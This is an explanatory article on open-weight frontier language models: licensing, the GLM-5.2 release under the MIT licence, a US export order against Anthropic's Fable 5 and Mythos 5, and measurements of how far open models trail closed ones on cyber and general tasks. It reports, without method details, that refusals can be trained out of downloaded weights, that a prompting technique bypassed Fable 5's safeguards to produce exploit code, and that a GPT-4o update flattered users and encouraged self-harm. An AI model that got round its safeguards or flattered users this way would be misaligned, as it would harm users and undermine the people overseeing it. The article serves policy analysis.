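# Open-weight frontier language models under permissive licences with no regional restrictions

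## What an open-weight release is, and what a licence can control

An open-weight language model is one that its developer publishes as files, which anyone can download and run without going through the developer. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release models this way, as Meta and OpenAI do with some of theirs. Closed models stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and customers use them over the internet. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a frontier-scale model (one close in size and ability to the strongest of its time), under the MIT licence and advertised "no regional limits". How much that phrase means depends on what the files let a person do and what the licence allows, which people often confuse.

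### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model predicts which fragment of text comes next. A program turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, the model's *weights*, to calculate each prediction. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an answer. During training, computers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the predictions become good. Training is the expensive part of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

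*Inference* means running a finished model to get an answer. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one on text in a language the developer neglected.

The finished files are quite portable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has about 117 billion weights. OpenAI compresses most of them to 4.25 bits each, so the download is about 65 gigabytes and the model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. At the same compression, a model with a trillion weights would take up roughly 530 gigabytes. That would fit on a cheap hard disk, but just holding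 it in memory would take seven 80-gigabyte chips, so a frontier-scale model is much easier to download than to run.

When a chatbot declines a request, it is often because the developer trained it to. This behaviour is also stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it with further training.

### From closed service to open source

Developers can keep a model to themselves, publish everything, or choose something in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples across this range. Outsiders cannot use Google's Flamingo at all, and they can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through a particular application. Programmers can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. Meta and DeepSeek took the larger step of letting anyone download the weights of Llama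 4 and R1. The BigScience research project went further with BLOOM and published the training data and code too.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not consider a model open source just because its weights have been released, though companies and journalists often call it that. Version 1.0 of the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking, and to study, modify and share it. The developer therefore has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Because developers cannot lawfully share some training data, the definition compromises by asking for a full description of all of it, plus a list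 of what others can obtain and where. A companion page from the Initiative adds to the required releases all the training data that the developer can legally share.

Most open-weight developers publish the weights and enough code to run them, but not the training code or the data. Their releases therefore don't meet the definition, however permissive the licence is.

A decent argument against the Initiative is that the weights are themselves the source. A program's source is the form a programmer would want in order to change it, and hardly anyone who wants to change a language model trains a new one instead of fine-tuning existing weights. The usual reply is that weights are more like a compiled program, which an outsider can patch without being able to see how it was built. The Open Source Initiative argues more practically that without the training code and data, outsiders cannot replicate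 the model's development or find out where a bias came from. *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from OpenUK, a British body for open technology, treats the question as unresolved. It also records that the Initiative's definition did not gain support and that usage has shifted towards "open weight", a term that at least describes accurately what the developer released.

How much of a model a developer publishes is separate from what the licence permits. BLOOM's makers published nearly everything but limited how it could be used, while DeepSeek published much less of R1 but chose the MIT licence, which allows practically anything. MIT and Apache 2.0 are *permissive licences*, which let anyone use, change and resell the work on light conditions such as keeping a copyright notice. Other licences contain a *use restriction*, which forbids certain purposes, such as weapons development, or a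 *territorial clause*, which withholds rights from people or companies in named countries or regions. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* finds that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have a licence the Initiative approves, but warns that this doesn't mean the models meet its AI definition.

### Three kinds of control

Controls over a model can be technical, legal or governmental. Technical controls are the most direct. Whoever runs the server can check who the customers are, monitor and filter their requests, close accounts and replace the model with a better one. The legal control is the licence. Governmental controls are export controls on what may leave a country, sanctions against dealing with named people or firms, and product law, which puts duties on companies that sell or deploy AI. A developer has no say over whether governmental controls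 apply.

A licence permits use of the weights on certain conditions, but the files run just as well for someone who ignores those conditions. To enforce one, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them. It is also unclear whether anyone owns rights in model weights, which are numbers computed by a machine. In its definition, the Open Source Initiative deliberately leaves open whether weights are "free by their nature" or need a licence to make them free. If courts decide that they are free by their nature, restrictive licences will have a weaker legal basis.

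Conditions also get lost on the way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that when people alter a model and upload the result, the original's use restrictions do not reliably survive in the new version. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and so has a stake in open release. The admission is more credible for that.)

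A developer who picks a permissive licence gives up most of even this, since it cannot use the licence to object to a use that the licence allows. But it can give up only its own rights. Even if Z.ai sets no regional limits, a government can still forbid companies within its reach to export, buy or deploy the model. Such rules work best against firms with a registered address. They may also apply to those who modify a model after its release. Tse and colleagues write that under European Union rules, a company that changes a general-purpose model significantly enough becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties.

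### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that looks as if it comes from a bank and tells the reader to confirm a password.

When someone sends the request to a hosted service, it comes from an account that may be linked to a payment card and a verified identity. A separate program, the input filter, may block the request before it reaches the model. If it gets through, the model may refuse. If the model complies, a second filter may block the email before the user receives it. The company can also keep records, which help it distinguish an account that makes forty such requests from a teacher who makes one for a class on fraud, and it can close accounts. If the model complies too readily, the company can change it for everyone.

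People regularly get closed models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. But these attempts happen on the developer's machines, so the developer has a chance of noticing them.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request, they need no account and the developer sees no record of it. The developer may have supplied filters with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that a user who has the model can trivially switch them off. The only remaining technical control is the model's trained refusal, which the user can remove, or which someone else may already have removed in an altered version they uploaded. The request breaks no term of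 a permissive licence, and if a different licence forbids fraud, the developer never learns of the breach. The criminal law on fraud still applies, but the police have to start from the messages in the victim's inbox because there is no company to ask for logs.

People very often use large open-weight models through a *host*, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. A host can apply nearly all the controls a closed developer can, including checking customers, filtering and logging use, and banning users. Tse and colleagues therefore see the websites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining points of control after a release. But a host can only withdraw its own service, so a customer it bans can go to another host.

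### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. OpenAI could not reverse this release as it had the GPT-4o update. It said on the day of release that if attackers altered the models, it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

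Taking down the download page helps somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal by platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Anyone more determined can look for a mirror, which is a copy that somebody else has put online, or use a copy already saved on a disk. Volunteers will also make compressed versions that fit on cheaper machines. Other people will fine-tune the original and publish the resulting models, called derivatives, under new names. A derivative keeps much of what the original could do, along with its faults, and a search for the original's name may not find it.

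The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, whereas a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. Releasing the next version under a stricter licence also does little to restrict the copies that people already hold under a permissive one.

A developer that keeps a model closed can therefore still release the weights later, but it cannot undo a release. This is the basic case for *staged release*, in which selected users get access first and the weights follow. The drawback of delay is that people who would have put the model to good use go without it in the meantime.

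### What people hope for, and what they fear

Many of the claimed benefits come from the absence of the developer's controls. A hospital may not want a log of its use to exist, even though that log would help the police, and a model on the hospital's own machines never sends patient records to anyone. A company that holds the weights does not depend on a supplier who might raise the price, retire the model or close the account. Researchers can check a developer's claims independently and do work that requires the weights, such as tracing how a model arrives at its output. People whose languages or professions the big developers neglect can adapt a model that they could not have afforded to train.

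The Open Source Initiative reports that open models account for 20% of usage by volume of text but only 4% of revenue. Their lower prices benefit buyers but leave less revenue to fund the next model.

Some of these benefits are smaller for frontier models. An organisation that cannot afford the hardware for a very large model will rent access to the model from a host, which then sees the organisation's data. The organisation can still change hosts.

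The main fear is that people will use a capable model to do harm, that nobody will be in a position to notice, and that nobody will be able to recall the model once the harm is known. Tse and colleagues argue that for the largest models this danger lies mainly with well-resourced groups, since running and altering such models takes serious computing power and skill. They also say that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. This seems to undercut much of their first point, at least where a careless host will run the altered version.

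Other concerns do not depend on malicious intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model carries over to every product that people build on it. There is also no agreement on who should be responsible for the damage when one person modifies a developer's model and another misuses it.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants all models open or all models closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the dilemma depends on the model: publishing the weights of some might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. A common way to sort models is by *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. A release adds little risk if a criminal can already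 get the same help elsewhere for free.

The test is sensible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a weakness in it. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small steps, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large increase in danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened so far but warns against reading that as evidence of safety.

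## GLM-5.2: a frontier-scale model under the MIT licence with no regional limits

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Four days earlier, the United States government had ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. The phrase "no regional limits" reads like a reply to that order, though Z.ai may not have meant it as one. The order shows that a government can cut off foreign customers' access to a closed model, a risk they might hope to avoid by downloading an open-weight one.

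### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according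 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Export controls usually cover goods and technology that leave a country. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it means the controls can apply to a foreign engineer working in California. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that indirect use can also count, for instance when a company's internal software passes a foreign employee's request to the model.

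The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not cover, could write the same exploit.

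This account comes from a company defending its product. If it is right, what the researchers extracted added almost no risk. The government may have worried more about what the next bypass would expose, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, and that withdrawing models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

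On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were around 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and ordinary customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19. Engadget also cites a Financial Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

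Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A firm in Germany or Brazil with a product built on an American model could reasonably conclude that it might lose access to the model in one evening because of a dispute it had no part in.

### The release

Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, made a public statement on 13 June, the day after the order. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, lists the MIT licence among the model's new features and describes it as "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

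The order probably did not cause the release, because a model of this size takes more than four days to train and Z.ai had already published the weights of its predecessors, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. But the order could have prompted the slogan about regions, which takes little time to write. By August 2026, Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, carried the model card's other selling points almost word for word but not that slogan. The omission makes no legal difference, because the permission comes from the licence.

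The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On some tasks it came closer to the leading models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it ranked second to Fable 5 on a leaderboard where people vote on models' web development work. The 61-point gap between them means that voters would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time.

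Z.ai gives the weights away and also sells access to the model through its own service. Releasing the weights did not obviously hurt the company, which has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42% during trading on 22 June.

### The MIT licence, clause by clause

Programmers have used the MIT licence for decades. It has one paragraph granting rights, one setting a condition and one disclaiming responsibility. The copy that comes with GLM-5.2 opens with a 2026 copyright line for Zhipu AI, Z.ai's former name.

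The licence's first paragraph gives "any person obtaining a copy" permission, free of charge, to deal in the software "without restriction", including by using, copying, modifying, merging, publishing, distributing, sublicensing and selling it. A host can therefore charge for access to GLM-5.2 and pay Z.ai nothing. A company can fine-tune the model, keep the result secret and sell it under its own brand. Nobody has to register, report how many users they have or share their improvements. The permission applies wherever someone got the files, even if they copied them from a friend's disk.

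The MIT licence was written for programs, and it defines "the Software" as software and its documentation. Model weights are not clearly either. A court would very likely still read the licence as covering them, since Z.ai attached it to a release that consists mostly of weights, but a licence drafted for models would mention weights explicitly.

The MIT licence's only condition, set out in its second paragraph, is that anyone who distributes a copy, or a substantial part of one, must include the copyright line and the text of the permission. This applies to someone who uploads a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, because it still contains most of the original. A host that only sells the model's output distributes no copy, so it doesn't have to include the notice, and its users may never learn which model they are using.

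In the licence's last paragraph, Z.ai supplies the files "as is" and disclaims liability for what happens when people use them. People who download GLM-5.2 therefore get none of the promises about uptime or compensation that large customers of closed services can often negotiate. The disclaimer applies only between Z.ai and those who take up the licence, so it doesn't bind third parties, such as a patient harmed by a hospital's software. In many countries, consumer law also limits how far a supplier can exclude its liability.

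Z.ai also disclaims any warranty of "noninfringement", a promise that the files do not violate anybody else's rights. This gap matters for a language model because developers train models on other people's writing, and courts disagree about whether the weights contain that writing. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. The same month the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because the weights did not store the pictures. Both were first-instance rulings. If the Munich view prevails, somebody who distributes GLM-5.2 in Germany could infringe an author's copyright even while complying with Z.ai's licence.

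The MIT licence does not list forbidden purposes or mention territory, so Z.ai did not have to add a term to remove regional limits. The slogan about having no regional limits would be equally true of every other model under the same licence.

The licence allows any use, so preventing misuse depends largely on which requests Z.ai trained the model to refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the model only by prompting it, so these results are a lower bound on what someone could get from an altered copy.

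### Patents, and the comparison with Apache 2.0

The MIT licence also does not mention patents, which can cover methods the files use as well as the copyright that covers the files themselves. For example, GLM-5.2 includes a technique called IndexShare, which reduces computation on long texts. If Z.ai held a patent on such a technique, it probably could not let people copy the model and then demand royalties for running it. The licence permits people to "use" and "sell" the software, and a court could find that this implies permission under any patent that would otherwise prevent them from doing so. But a defendant would have to argue for this implied licence, and its scope is unclear.

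Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence and the one OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, covers patents explicitly. Each contributor licenses any of its patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the work. Anyone who sues on the claim that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licences they received for it. Its terms are slightly stricter than MIT's. People who pass on modified files must mark them as changed, and they get no general right to use the licensor's trademarks.

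Neither licence protects users from patent claims by third parties. Z.ai can grant only the rights it owns, and GLM-5.2's method of handling long texts builds on work by DeepSeek.

Apache 2.0 also describes its grants as worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable, apart from the penalty for suing. The MIT licence uses none of these words. If Z.ai had wanted the licence text, as well as its advertising, to say that there are no regional limits, Apache 2.0 would have been the better choice.

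### Whether anyone could withdraw the permission

The MIT licence is not expressly irrevocable, so a licensor who received nothing in return could arguably withdraw it. The usual answer is that someone who has built a product in reliance on the licence can hold the licensor to it. Even if Z.ai had the better argument, it would struggle to revoke the licence, because it would have to withdraw permission from a great many people whose names it does not know, in countries whose courts might disagree.

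A government would also struggle to disable GLM-5.2 everywhere. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June disabled Fable 5 everywhere because one company controlled every copy. A similar order to Z.ai would stop the company's own service and its official downloads, but it would not affect a hospital with the files on its own machines. Z.ai posted the files on both Hugging Face, which is American, and ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, so even removing the two official pages would take the cooperation of two rival governments.

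### Whether copyright protects weights at all

All of this assumes that Z.ai has a copyright to license. It clearly has one in the code that comes with the model, but the Open Source Initiative leaves open whether weights can be copyrighted, and no court has settled the question.

The argument that copyright does not protect GLM-5.2's weights is fairly strong in American law. A copyrighted work needs a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and no human chose any of the model's 753 billion weights. The expense of training does not make them copyrightable either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because hard work without originality earns no copyright.

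The argument for copyright in the weights is that they result from creative choices by Z.ai's engineers, who decided which texts to include, in what proportions and in what order. However, copyright does not cover methods, and choosing a good training recipe looks more like a method than like authorship. Copyright does protect a compiled program, which also consists of numbers nobody typed, because a person wrote the source. But a compiler translates the programmer's own expression, whereas training extracts patterns from the expression of millions of other people.

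Europe has a separate right that protects investment in databases. It covers investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data, and it is generally open only to makers based in the European Union, so Z.ai would have difficulty using it. Trade secrecy protects the weights of closed models quite well, but it ends when the owner publishes them.

The uncertainty over whether Z.ai holds a copyright in GLM-5.2 matters little to someone who wants to use the model. If Z.ai has a copyright, the licence gives permission, and if it has none, no permission is needed. The only difference is that without a copyright, the duty to pass on the licence notice would be hard to enforce.

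### What "no regional limits" cannot do

The promise binds only Z.ai, and several kinds of rule still apply where the user is.

An American host that offers GLM-5.2 must still turn away customers whom the US Treasury has sanctioned. American export rules largely exempt software that is already public, so they are hard to apply to a plain copy of the model, but the exemption does not cover a company's unpublished improvements to it. A French clinic that sends patient records to a host in China has to satisfy European rules on transferring personal data abroad. It can avoid that transfer by running the model on its own machines, but it keeps its other duties towards patients' data. A manufacturer that puts GLM-5.2 inside a medical device needs the same approvals as with any other model.

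Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. Nobody may supply the foreign organisations on this list with American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules without a government licence. The listing restricts what others can send Z.ai, but it does not forbid Americans to download what Z.ai publishes, as CAISI's use of the weights illustrates. An American company can legally run GLM-5.2, but it should ask a lawyer before sending Z.ai unpublished engineering work.

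Hosts add their own terms. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 through a trial service and gives the deployment area as global. It lists the MIT licence as additional information, after its own trial terms and model agreement. Anyone who wants only Z.ai's terms to apply has to download the files.

The promise also applies only to the models for which Z.ai makes it. When the company announced GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it did not release the weights immediately.

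### Who can run it

Permission to run GLM-5.2 is of limited use to anyone without the hardware to load it. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts the number of weights in the files at 753,329,940,480. Z.ai's figure is 744 billion, and the difference is probably an extra component that drafts several words ahead to speed up answers. Z.ai publishes each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the full version comes to about 1,507 gigabytes.

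Quantisation makes the files smaller by storing each weight less precisely. Z.ai publishes an 8-bit version, known as FP8, that takes up half the space. A 238-gigabyte version reportedly also exists, which works out to about 2.5 bits per weight. The table shows how many data-centre chips it takes just to hold each version, for chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and for Nvidia's H200, which has 141.

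| Version | Bits per weight | Approximate size | 80 GB chips | 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 1,507 GB | 19 | 11 |
| FP8 | 8 | 753 GB | 10 | 6 |
| Compressed | 2.5 | 238 GB | 3 | 2 |

The 8-bit version is the realistic choice for most organisations. CAISI used it, on H200 and newer chips, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own customers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results with it, which suggests that this much compression does little harm to performance. Those results don't show that the same is true at 2.5 bits, where each weight can take only about six different values on average.

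These counts don't include the memory needed for a conversation. As a model processes text, it stores some numbers for each token (a word or fragment of one) to use later. The dimensions SemiAnalysis lists imply that GLM-5.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 90 kilobytes per token, or 94 gigabytes for the longest text the model accepts, about a million tokens. A standard server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. After loading the 8-bit weights, it could serve three conversations of that length at once, or many more short ones.

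Memory is a bigger obstacle to running GLM-5.2 than computation because the model is a *mixture of experts*. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one shared by every token. Processing each token uses roughly 40 billion weights, but all 753 billion have to be readily accessible because the next token may need different experts.

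Tom's Hardware concludes that the model needs a cluster of data-centre chips or a workstation with a lot of memory, and that it slows down sharply on texts longer than tens of thousands of tokens. A hobbyist with 256 gigabytes of memory could just about load the smallest version. Universities, hospital groups and medium-sized companies can run the 8-bit version if they are willing to buy or rent a server, and so can any government or well-funded criminal organisation. Hosts in China do not need American chips. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model's predecessor from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes adapting that model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's.

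Most people will rent the model instead. Tom's Hardware gives Z.ai's price as about $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $10 and $50 for Fable 5. On a test of producing business documents, Fable 5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 but cost an average of $31 per task, compared with $2.40 for GLM-5.2.

At those prices, self-hosting rarely saves money. If a company rented eight chips at an illustrative $3 an hour each, the $24 it spent every hour would buy about 5.5 million output tokens from Z.ai. To break even, it would have to generate about 1,500 tokens per second around the clock, or somewhat fewer once input charges are counted. A company that runs GLM-5.2 itself is mostly paying for privacy and the assurance that nobody can switch the model off.

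### How much computing went into it

Regulators often classify models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Z.ai has not published a total for GLM-5.2, but *GLM-5* provides enough information to estimate the total for its predecessor's main training.

The standard approximation is six operations per weight per token. To make a prediction the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. In a mixture of experts only the active weights count. GLM-5 has 40 billion of those, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

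6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 744 billion weights by mistake would give 1.3 × 10^26 operations, nearly nineteen times the correct total. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (around 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100) would need about 540 years to perform the correct total. Two thousand of them would take roughly 100 days.

The estimate is probably low. It leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This probably makes only a modest difference, because Z.ai used long texts only in a later stage that accounts for about 1.5 trillion of the tokens. Leaving out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, matters more. *GLM-5* describes three rounds of it but does not give the compute they took. The estimate also excludes experiments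 and abandoned runs, though regulators might not count those.

GLM-5.2 also had further training after GLM-5, of unknown size, which could put it above a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. GLM-5's main training used about two thirds of that amount. If all the training after that added another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half of the original amount, GLM-5.2 would pass the threshold. The published figures are not enough for an outsider to tell whether it did.

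## Measuring how far downloadable models trail closed ones

*Capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. It compares the two more directly than the amount of computing that went into them, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months. Other estimates from that year range from about two to eight months, sometimes for the same model.

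### Computing a lag

An open model's lag on a test is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and its own release. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached at least the same score.

Take Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives K2.6 151.60. Two OpenAI models fall just short of that: GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.00, and GPT-5.1, from 13 November, has 149.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November with 153.45, so it counts as the first closed model to match K2.6:

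20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days ≈ 5 months

A small error in the score can change the estimated lag a lot. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's error range for K2.6 is much wider, from 148.44 to 159.28. At the top of that range, K2.6 would be level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. These extremes probably exaggerate the uncertainty, since an error in the index tends to move every model's score in the same direction.

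The method also somewhat understates how far open models trail. It counts K2.6 as matching Gemini 3 Pro, even though K2.6 scored almost two points lower. The lag is also shortest on the day an open model is released, and then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If none had come out before GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the best downloadable model would have been nearly seven months behind by then.

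### AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on short tasks and long simulated attacks. AISI picked these two because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

The 70 short tasks each need a particular skill, such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

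GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI left 26 tasks out of this comparison to include older models. When it ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

AISI tests the long attacks on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

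GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro trailed by at least seven months on this range.

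AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so results on them are a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended company.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has apparently narrowed, even though closed models improved quickly up to February 2026. But AISI warns against extrapolating from this trend. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, and the study cannot show how long open models will need to match them. AISI also says its results don't support conclusions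 about abilities other than cyber.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to them. Their safeguards barely interfered with the tests. The lag may also matter less to an attacker than it seems, because the open models cost less to run. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so the price of one solution from Opus 4.5 would buy about 45 from V4-Pro. Extra attempts with V4-Pro help only on steps where it sometimes succeeds.

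### Estimates of general ability

Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability is among the shortest. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed by four months on average, or eight points on the index. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap looks wider in points than in months. Epoch's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months and about seven points. The general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank, though one release can easily shift an average by a month.

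CAISI found a longer lag. It evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI combines benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

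p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values for each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

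CAISI's later comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a general lag of six months. Its comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber implies a lag of four months, which matches the lag on AISI's short tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's October 2026 estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

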